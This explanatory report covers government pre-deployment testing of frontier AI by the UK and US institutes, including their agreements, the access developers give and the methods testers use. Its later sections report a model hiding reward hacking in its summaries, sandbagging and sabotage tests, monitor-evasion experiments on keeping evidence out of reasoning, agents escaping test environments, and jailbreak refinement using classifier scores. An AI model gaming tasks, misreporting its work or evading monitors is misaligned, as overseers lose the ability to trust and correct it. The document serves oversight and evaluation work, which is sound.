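# Government pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models built in another country

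## Why governments test models before release, and who does it

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Developers test their own models this way, and since 2024 two government bodies have also done so with the developers' agreement. These are the UK's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) and a centre in the US Department of Commerce that has been renamed twice (the US institute). Both have worked mainly with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco. These companies are foreign to the UK institute, which has no legal power to demand access to their models.

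### Models, safeguards and the moment of release

A frontier AI model is a program that has learnt from very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. What it has learnt is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers send in requests. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, so testers don't need permission.

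"Frontier model" is a looser term. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government paper that founded the institute, acknowledges that people dispute the term's meaning and uses it for the cutting edge of the technology. It adds that the institute would also look at narrower systems with a high potential for harm. Testers need a more usable definition. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says its staff concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability, and that one way to identify these is by the amount of computing used to train them. The staff admitted that this could miss other systems that pose risks.

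Developers normally add safeguards to the models they sell: they train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it. Testers want to know how hard these safeguards are to get past, and what the model could do for someone who had got past them. Refusals are very little help with the second question, because a model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may or may not know the method, and the two cases can look the same from outside. A developer can help by supplying a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Otherwise, testers may have to break the safeguards before they can measure what the model can do.

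Release often happens in stages. A developer's own staff often use a new model first, for programming and research. Selected partners may get it next, and the public last or never. A test that ends the day before the public launch may come long after people started using the model. It can still help show what customers might do with the model, but it comes late for the dangers that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) places before public deployment: misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by the system itself.

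Both testers and developers have moved towards this view. In 2024 the UK institute's staff already thought it would be better to test models at intervals throughout their lives, for instance when a model still in training overtakes the best existing one, or when a released model gains new tools. By October 2026 they were warning, in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. If that is right, public release is rather late to first give a government access.

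### What a government's own test adds

The popular argument for government testing is that nobody should rely on AI companies to "mark their own homework", as Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, put it in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). A developer gains from launching early, and it chooses which dangers to look for and how hard to look. Sunak slightly exaggerated when he claimed that only developers had tested new models until then. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government acknowledged that a few private organisations were also evaluating the most advanced systems. But companies did most of the testing themselves, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results.

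A university or a specialist firm could test models independently, so the case for a government tester rests largely on access to secret information. To judge whether a model gives real help towards a chemical weapon, for example, the tester has to know which steps stop most people who try to make one, and much of that knowledge is classified or too sensitive to share. According to the founding paper, this is why only governments can run evaluations that touch national security.

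Governments also want the information for themselves. The UK institute's stated mission in 2023 was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. A ministry that learns in advance that a new model is much better at breaking into computer networks can warn the people who defend them and write better-informed policy. This reason applies wherever the developer is based, because a model launched in San Francisco can be in use in Manchester the same day, and the British government has to deal with the consequences whether or not it examined the model beforehand.

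These tests do not certify that a model is safe. In 2023 the government ruled out having the AI Security Institute designate any system as "safe", and it left responsibility for release with the developers. A year later the institute judged the science too young for testers to give confident assurances of safety. This is partly because a test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but when a test doesn't show this, the testers may only have missed the right prompt or tool. Pre-deployment testing gives a government early knowledge and a chance to persuade the company, which still decides whether to launch.

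### The Bletchley pledge and the two institutes

Governments first took on this role together at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Every country there signed a general declaration on the risks of AI. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, drew attention to China's signature because some people had told the government not to invite China. The agreement on testing came from a smaller session on the second day, attended by companies and what Sunak called "like-minded governments". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, does not list China among the participants. It lists ten countries (the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore), the European Union, and ten companies, eight of which were clearly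 American.

The participants acknowledged that the risks of new models need rigorous assessment both before and after deployment. Governments recognised that they had an increasing role in ensuring outside testing of models "developed within their countries", under their own laws and in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". Countries where the models are only used remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, and governments planned to share test results with them where this could be done safely. Under this division, most of the work falls to the United States, while nearly every other country, including Britain, is among those that receive results. The statement did not require companies to hand over models by any particular date, and it set no penalty for declining.

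Britain wanted to run its own tests. It set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute at the summit. The founding paper describes the institute as a research body that "is not a regulator". Its early tests were to cover four areas: help for people who want to cause harm, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and the possibility that humans lose control of a system. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and the paper states that the government would "seek" the same for the institute. In February 2024, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute reported that it had begun testing models before deployment. Now called the AI Security Institute, it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and puts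 its resources at more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that security had been the focus from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the four areas of 2023. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed. The institute's current research areas include the control of misaligned systems and the ability of models to copy themselves, although Meyer thought it had dropped its work on the danger of AI escaping human control.

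The US institute began in the same week as the British one. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced that the department would create the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was to support the department's duties under an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed a few days earlier. Its tasks were to help develop standards for testing models, provide environments where researchers could run tests, and work with sister institutes in allied countries, including the British one. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding, normally non-binding statements of intent, with OpenAI and Anthropic.

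When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded Biden's order, but the institute survived. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the centre kept its testing role. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks included assessing the systems of America's adversaries and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

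On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its British counterpart was using that name by 12 October. The centre has not narrowed its work to superintelligence in the ordinary sense of a machine that surpasses the best human minds. The order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Work that the centre published earlier in 2026 still carries the name CAISI.

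### Domestic and foreign developers

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements with the companies, but the US institute has more leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, so refusing the US institute means refusing a government that can legislate over them and decide whether to buy their products. The UK's AI Security Institute can offer expertise and a second opinion, and in 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies, partly to work "hand in glove with the US". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to compel any company to share a model and relies on goodwill. They no longer consider that goodwill certain, because in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews,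 and 17 days passed before access returned.

Parliament could change the law to make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, though this might have less effect than hoped. A company that objected could launch elsewhere first, and the model would be running on servers in America, where British inspectors have no right of entry.

The US institute's position is complicated because it examines American companies and, under the same remit, defends them against foreign regulators. Britain has a smaller frontier AI industry to protect, which may make its institute a more detached judge of American models. The UK institute's published work depends heavily on foreign models. The named models whose dangerous abilities it has assessed come overwhelmingly from American developers, with a few from Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro. The US institute also tests foreign models, including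 GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it can test without the company's consent because the model's weights are public.

Google DeepMind is partly British and partly American, so it does not fit clearly on either side of this division. It was founded in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, but Google, a Californian company, bought it in 2014, and staff in both countries work on its Gemini models. The Bletchley statement names Google and Google DeepMind as separate participants. It refers to models "developed within their countries", which could make either government responsible for Gemini. Britain has real authority over an employer in London, but so far it has not used that authority to require tests. It tests DeepMind's models by invitation, and the expanded research partnership that the UK institute announced with the company in December 2025 is based on a memorandum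 of understanding. The American government can make requests to Google, as the owner.

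## What the agreements promise

Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind is one of several agreements on testing that governments and developers have made since 2023. The British and American governments have an agreement with each other. The US institute also has agreements with developers, and Britain has separate arrangements with many of the same companies. A promise in one agreement does not carry over to another. For example, the published terms of the partnership between the two governments do not entitle the UK institute to examine a model just because a developer has shown it to the Americans.

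### Between the two governments

Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, then the British technology secretary and the American commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government announced it the next day in *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), and also published a note of its "key elements", *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). According to the note, the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, do technical research together and explore exchanges of staff. They also intended to carry out at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model". That wording covers a model already in public use, so the published terms did not promise any joint testing before release. The institutes nonetheless tested unreleased models together later that year.

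AISI, the UK institute, described the deal more broadly, as an agreement to test models jointly and "share model access". Model access is missing from both the government's note and the list of joint activities that Donelan gave Parliament two weeks later, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). Under both, the institutes share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". So if a developer's contract with one institute forbids that institute to pass on a model or test results, the partnership leaves that restriction in place. The full memorandum may contain more than the note, but under the published terms Britain has to get model access from the companies.

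The governments renewed the link after President Trump returned to office, in the Technology Prosperity Deal they signed on 18 September 2025. The deal mostly concerns AI infrastructure, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Its text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, has one clause on the two institutes, which are to work towards best practice in measurement and standards, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The clause does not mention joint tests or access to models. The deal creates no legal obligations, and either government can end it by giving notice. If they can't agree on an end date, it ends 180 days after the notice.

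### Between the US institute and the developers

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* describes each one as a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

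NIST did not release the memoranda. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Their terms can only be inferred from the institute's own description. The companies seem to have accepted in principle that the government could see a model before customers did and keep testing it afterwards. They probably also accepted that American staff would discuss at least some findings with British staff, since the institute announced this openly. It is unclear from the announcement whether British staff could use the models under these memoranda.

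The announcement doesn't specify how many days the institute would have before a launch, or who decides which models count as "major". It also doesn't mention helpful-only versions, the right to publish results, or what happens if a company stops co-operating. The memoranda are probably not binding, since such documents usually aren't, though an unpublished text could contain binding clauses on points such as confidentiality.

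The 2024 terms are no longer in force. On 5 May 2026 the centre also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (the developer of Grok). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs". The centre did not say when it renegotiated them.

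The 2026 announcement describes the terms in more detail than the previous one. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give feedback through a taskforce of national security specialists that the centre convenes. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards or none. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

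Two changes of emphasis matter to Britain. The agreements are now also meant to inform the American government about "the state of international AI competition", a purpose the 2024 announcement did not mention. The new announcement also omits the UK institute, which the 2024 one named as a partner. This doesn't prove that the new terms exclude the institute, since a press release about American companies has no particular reason to mention Britain. But the public commitment to work with the British on feedback to developers was already gone months before the White House asked those developers to hold new models back from the UK institute.

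### Between Britain and the developers

Britain had a promise of access more than a year before the American memoranda. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told London Tech Week, an industry conference, that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. Neither institute existed yet, and the Bletchley summit was months away. This was Sunak's public account of what the three companies had agreed to do, and "early access" could mean, for example, weeks with an unreleased model or being among the first to use it on launch day.

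By the following spring, people were complaining that the companies had not kept their promises. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Politico had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share their models with the UK institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had given it pre-deployment access. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model available to the public.

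On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether the institute had received the models that developers were about to release, as he understood the companies had agreed at Bletchley. He also asked whether developers had changed their models at the institute's request. Donelan answered that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement, but she would not name them because this was "highly commercially sensitive information". She did not say whether developers had changed any models, only that the government expected "relevant action" where the institute found risks (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

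Clark's committee went further in a report that May, writing that the complaints, if true, would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust. Computer Weekly reported that the committee wanted the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and disclose whether any developer had declined to make a change. It also wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons. Clark said in comments carried by Wired-Gov that under the Bletchley agreement "developers would submit new models" to the institute.

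Clark's version of the commitment is stronger than the Bletchley text, which did not oblige any company to hand over a model. The case against Meta is particularly weak because Sunak had not named it among the companies offering early access. He had named OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are harder to excuse. Still, the dispute was hard to resolve because no published text defined the companies' obligations.

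Access improved later. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute was receiving recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Sunak had named the same three companies in 2023. The minister did not list Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

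Britain has also signed memoranda with the three companies and, unlike the US institute, has published the texts. It signed with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda cover much more than testing. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, for instance, also covers scientific research, start-ups and data on how people use AI at work. All three are voluntary and not legally binding.

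The agreements are loosely worded on testing. Under the technical information section of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, collaboration "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the UK institute, with a new programme for sharing information about capabilities and risks. That section does not mention access to unreleased models. The firmest commitment is in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), under which the company gives the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models", but the text does not define "priority" or specify that access comes before release. The memorandum lasts 36 months, and the party on the company's side is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

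On the same day, the UK institute and Google DeepMind announced a second memorandum, on research. The company's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes its subject as "foundational security and safety research". AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data and ideas, joint publications and two initial topics. These are how to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and how AI affects the economy. The institute treats the memorandum as an addition to two years of work on testing, so its access to Gemini does not come from this agreement.

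A partnership between the UK institute and Microsoft followed in May 2026. Microsoft's agreement with the US institute, announced that same month, provides for evaluations before deployment. The British agreement, as described in AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, covers how to evaluate high-risk capabilities, how to test safeguards, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the British work in almost the same words, and neither description includes a promise to show the UK institute an unreleased model.

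### What a non-binding agreement does

A memorandum that no court will enforce can still change what people do. A company's engineers can see from it that their management has approved the work, and the institute has someone to call when a new model is nearly ready. The memorandum also puts the company's intentions on record, which makes backing out more awkward.

The government learns about new capabilities early, and the company gets free testing by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and cyberattacks that it can't lawfully find out for itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-deployment evaluations, and developers generally prefer to learn about these before their customers do. The agreements also have political benefits. When OpenAI signed with the US institute, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that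 it was important for such testing to happen "at a national level", as Nextgov/FCW reported. He didn't say why, but a company may well prefer one federal tester to separate rules in every state.

The British memoranda also tie testing to a wider commercial and scientific relationship. Google DeepMind's covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer, a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum, and priority access for British scientists to its research tools. It rules out any advantage for Google in bidding for public contracts. A company that hopes to work with a government on these projects still has reason to stay on good terms with its testers, and a government that wants these tools may hesitate to object if a model arrives late or not at all.

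A company that declines to share a model breaks no British law. Only Parliament, not a memorandum between a minister and a company, could give the UK institute the power to demand models. Britain also has no general system for approving AI models before they go on sale. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the House of Lords, asking Narayan in February 2026 which regulators could block an AI system from deployment. His main example was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decisions. He said that for most other uses, regulators check after release whether a company has complied with the law.

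Chakrabarti contrasted this with medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan thought AI "much more similar to, say, the internet", and he called voluntary testing before release and enforcement afterwards an "appropriate starting position". The analogy is convenient for the government but only partly convincing, because a frontier model comes from one identifiable company that chooses its release date, whereas the internet had many sources and no launch date at which an inspector could have examined it.

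Ministers can then apply only informal pressure, by complaining privately, threatening to legislate, or naming the company in public. Clark's committee wanted them to name companies, but Donelan's insistence on commercial secrecy shows why they might not. If the public doesn't know which models the institute has tested, it can't tell which ones a developer held back, so the developer's reputation doesn't suffer.

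### The case for a legal power

British ministers have at times said they would ask Parliament for firmer access. According to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation, former technology secretary Peter Kyle said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. ControlAI also says that the government, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, promised to give the institute a statutory basis. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described the government as already drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI. By July 2026 the emphasis had changed. When peers asked about AI legislation, a minister pointed them to a "regulation for growth Bill" and to the institute's existing work, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

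Pressure for a law grew in September, after a summer when AI agents escaped from several test environments. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on an event in Parliament on 7 September where speakers called for a licensing system for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, including in cases such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. It wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and to move responsibility from the organisations that deploy these systems to the companies that build them. A bill on these lines would not necessarily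 give the UK institute a right to examine unreleased models.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the "lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee praises the institute's work under the voluntary system but says that voluntary co-operation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute's safety assessment differs from the company's. It also argues on constitutional grounds that a government answerable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts, rather than the developer, as happens under present arrangements.

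The government has kept the voluntary system without ruling out a change. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 28 April, Narayan (2026) said that regulators should deal with nearly all AI systems at the point of use, and noted that the institute had by then tested more than 30 models. In July he added that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In *Artificial intelligence update*, on 7 September, the day of the event in Parliament, Narayan (2026) set out the official response to the summer's incidents: £115 million for two programmes, on biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents, along with new security guidance and a possible strengthening of cyber-security rules. He did not propose a power to obtain models. When the business committee wrote to him about regulation the following week, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was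 keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

His view of the danger had changed more than his policy. In February he told the human rights committee that AI was not "some radically new magical thing". In September he warned that if capabilities advance faster than the means of controlling them, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". The second view makes it hard to be relaxed about whether the testers can see the models.

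There are still decent arguments for caution about legislating. Most of the leading developers are beyond Britain's "jurisdictional reach", as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. A law would also have to define what a company must submit. eWEEK points out that testing a bare model is different from testing an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection, and that the agent may be much more dangerous. Compulsion might also give testers less useful access. Parliament can order a company to provide a model by a certain date, but it is harder to make its engineers cooperate, and a good test depends on their help with helpful-only versions and with the tools that bring out a model's full abilities.

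The argument that voluntary access already works was fair in July 2026 but much weaker by the end of September, after the White House's request. A British statute would have given the developer a legal reason to refuse that request, which the voluntary memorandum did not. It would not have removed the problem, because a developer facing both a British legal duty and a US request could have delayed its British launch.

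The business committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap from the lack of a right of access, and Parliament could close either gap without the other. If the institute had only a right of access, it could insist on testing a model and report that it was dangerous, but the developer could still release it.

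## What access the testers were given

Access to an unreleased model can range from a login that works for a few days to a copy of the model on a government's own computers. Higher levels of access generally let testers see or change more of the system. Companies do not grant these levels in a fixed order, and access varies from one model to the next. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). The week before, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release, according to a government spokesperson in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

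### Queries to a nearly finished model

The lowest level of access is roughly what a paying customer gets, but earlier. The tester sends text to the model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) and reads the reply. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. The tester can ask thousands of questions, give the model tools, set it long tasks and score the results, but can't see why the model gave an answer or whether a separate filter blocked a reply the model would have given. Testers also usually have little time. Some outside reviewers have had less than a week before release, and others more than 20 working days.

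The UK institute's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 was probably close to this level. Anthropic disclosed in its model card, a short document about the model and its tests, that the institute had tested a "near-final model" and shared the results with its American counterpart. A critic inferred in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that the institute had received "maximally shallow access". The critic reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper, and that the card described the techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The critic thought shallow access was better than nothing, but warned that testers limited to it might miss dangerous abilities that users, with far more time and newer techniques, would later bring out.

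The warning is sound regardless of what happened in June 2024, but the inference is weaker. It is based mostly on what a short document omits, and a company can share an "internal" technique with a government without announcing it.

A developer can also give testers earlier access by sharing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved throughout training. An institute that tests several checkpoints can see how fast an ability is growing, and the developer has more time to respond. But an early checkpoint may behave differently from the model that customers eventually use. By September 2025 both institutes had received systems "at various stages of model development", according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

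The UK AI Security Institute has since tested pre-release snapshots of at least four Claude models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and the institute reports testing snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The fourth model was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards for general use, alongside it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the institute's cyber testers worked with "early checkpoints".

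### A refusal, with and without a helpful-only version

A helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, changes what a tester can learn. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. It writes 100 questions about practical laboratory problems, with answers that experts have agreed on. The ordinary version of the model refuses 90 of them and answers six of the other ten correctly.

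A score of 6 out of 100 is a fair measure of what a casual user would get, but a very poor measure of the model's knowledge. The real score could be anywhere from 6 to 96, depending on how many of the 90 missing answers would have been right.

The institute now asks a helpful-only version the same questions, and it answers every one. Its score distinguishes two cases in which the first test would have given the same result. If it gets 70 right, the model is capable but its refusals concealed this, and a lot depends on how well the safeguards hold. If it gets 12 right, the model would be little use to an attacker even without safeguards.

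Testing the helpful-only version can't show whether an attacker could extract those 70 answers from the product on sale. The institute has to attack the protected version to find that out, so it needs both. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI gave each institute a "representative launch checkpoint" and another with reduced refusals on cyber questions. The American specialists probed the launch versions and switched to the less restricted model when they met a refusal.

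A tester without access to an unprotected version of the model has to find a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets past the safeguards. This takes up testing time and makes a poor result harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the jailbreak may have confused it. The jailbreak's effect on performance can be small. OpenAI applied its strongest automated jailbreak to GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, with the blocking system switched off. The model solved 83.0% of tasks in a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.6% without the jailbreak. But OpenAI could make that comparison only because it could switch off the blocking. An outside tester limited to the protected version would not know how much the jailbreak had reduced the model's performance.

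Tests on helpful-only versions can also be misleading. Anthropic did much of its biological testing of Mythos 5 on an early helpful-only version, which it expected to perform similarly to the final model but did not directly compare with it. That version also showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of the sensitive biology tasks, though Anthropic thought this made no significant difference to its conclusions. An institute that receives a similar version needs to check for the same problems, or it may mistake a remaining tendency to refuse or underperform for a lack of knowledge.

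### Safeguards switched off, and what the companies shared in 2025

When an attack on a released model fails, the tester may not know whether the model itself refused or one of the company's classifiers (programs that label text as harmful or harmless) blocked the answer. Switching off one protection at a time shows which it was. Companies may also close the accounts of people who keep trying, and switching that off lets testers continue their work.

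Live safeguard scores show testers whether a failed attempt came closer to working. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a message got through, but a tester who sees a classifier's score fall from, say, 0.9 to 0.6 after a change of wording can keep revising until the message gets through. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a weakness that took the tester two days to find might take a criminal without the scores much longer.

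On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of what they had shared. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes separate projects with the two institutes. According to Anthropic's post, both institutes received early classifiers and systems at various stages, but elsewhere the post refers only to "government red-teamers", meaning officials who are permitted to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. It is therefore unclear whether each institute received every item in the last column.

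| Kind of access | OpenAI to the UK institute | OpenAI to the US institute | Anthropic to government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased systems | Non-public prototypes of its safeguards | Early access to ChatGPT Agent | Systems at various stages of development; early versions of its classifiers |
| Fewer protections | Helpful-only variants; selected safeguards and enforcement switched off; custom configurations | None listed | Versions from completely unprotected to fully protected; helpful-only variants |
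| Live safeguard data | Reasoning text of its safety monitors | None listed | Classifier scores |
| Internal information | Policy guidance on biological misuse; details of safeguard design | None listed | Safeguard architecture; known vulnerabilities; safeguards reports; detailed content policy, with prohibited requests and evaluation criteria |

OpenAI's two columns differ partly because the institutes were doing different work. The UK institute was attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the switched-off protections and policy guidance directly helped with that. The US institute was looking for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It used its early access mainly to learn how the system was built, and attacked the released version later. OpenAI had also been working with the US institute for more than a year on testing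 models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, but the post does not describe the access involved.

The internal documents were probably more useful than they sound. A tester who has the company's list of prohibited requests can tell a safeguard failure from an answer the company meant to allow, and a list of known vulnerabilities keeps testers from spending time rediscovering them. The company still chooses what to share, and neither post mentions training data.

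Both companies had an interest in appearing co-operative, but the posts are specific, and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the main point, that the UK institute had "in-depth model access" including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. OpenAI's staff met the British testers about once a week from May 2025, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. This was much more access than the critic inferred in June 2024, although the earlier test went somewhat deeper than the model card revealed.

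Private firms may now get access this deep. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations a custom API, live classifier labels and the reasoning text of its safety monitor. The testing began on 3 June 2026 and lasted more than a month. The access given to these firms is not evidence of what either institute received.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Customers often see only a summary of a model's written reasoning. A tester with the full text can catch things that the model conceals in its final answer. When the UK institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol tasks with impossibly high target scores, the model often played down or left out its cheating when it summarized its work for the user, even though it described the same strategy as cheating in its reasoning.

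OpenAI was slower than Anthropic to share its models' full reasoning. Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, and had the full reasoning for the three Claude models but not for GPT-5. OpenAI had already given the UK institute the reasoning of the monitors that guard its products, so access can evidently differ between two projects with the same company. The institute got the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so OpenAI's system card advises caution about comparisons that rely on that reasoning.

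For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the UK institute access to the model's full reasoning and, more unusually, to the probabilities of certain tokens, through a non-public API. Tokens are the small pieces of text from which a language model builds its answer, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The testers' new methods for making artificial scenarios more realistic relied on these probabilities. Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

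Before Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, the institute also tested how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving. In one experiment, the model carried out a legitimate task while secretly attempting a harmful one, and a second AI system watched for signs of misbehavior. In another, the testers gave Mythos 5 rules for its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can follow such rules might also be able to keep evidence of misbehavior out of its written reasoning. Mythos 5 followed the rules 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for Mythos Preview.

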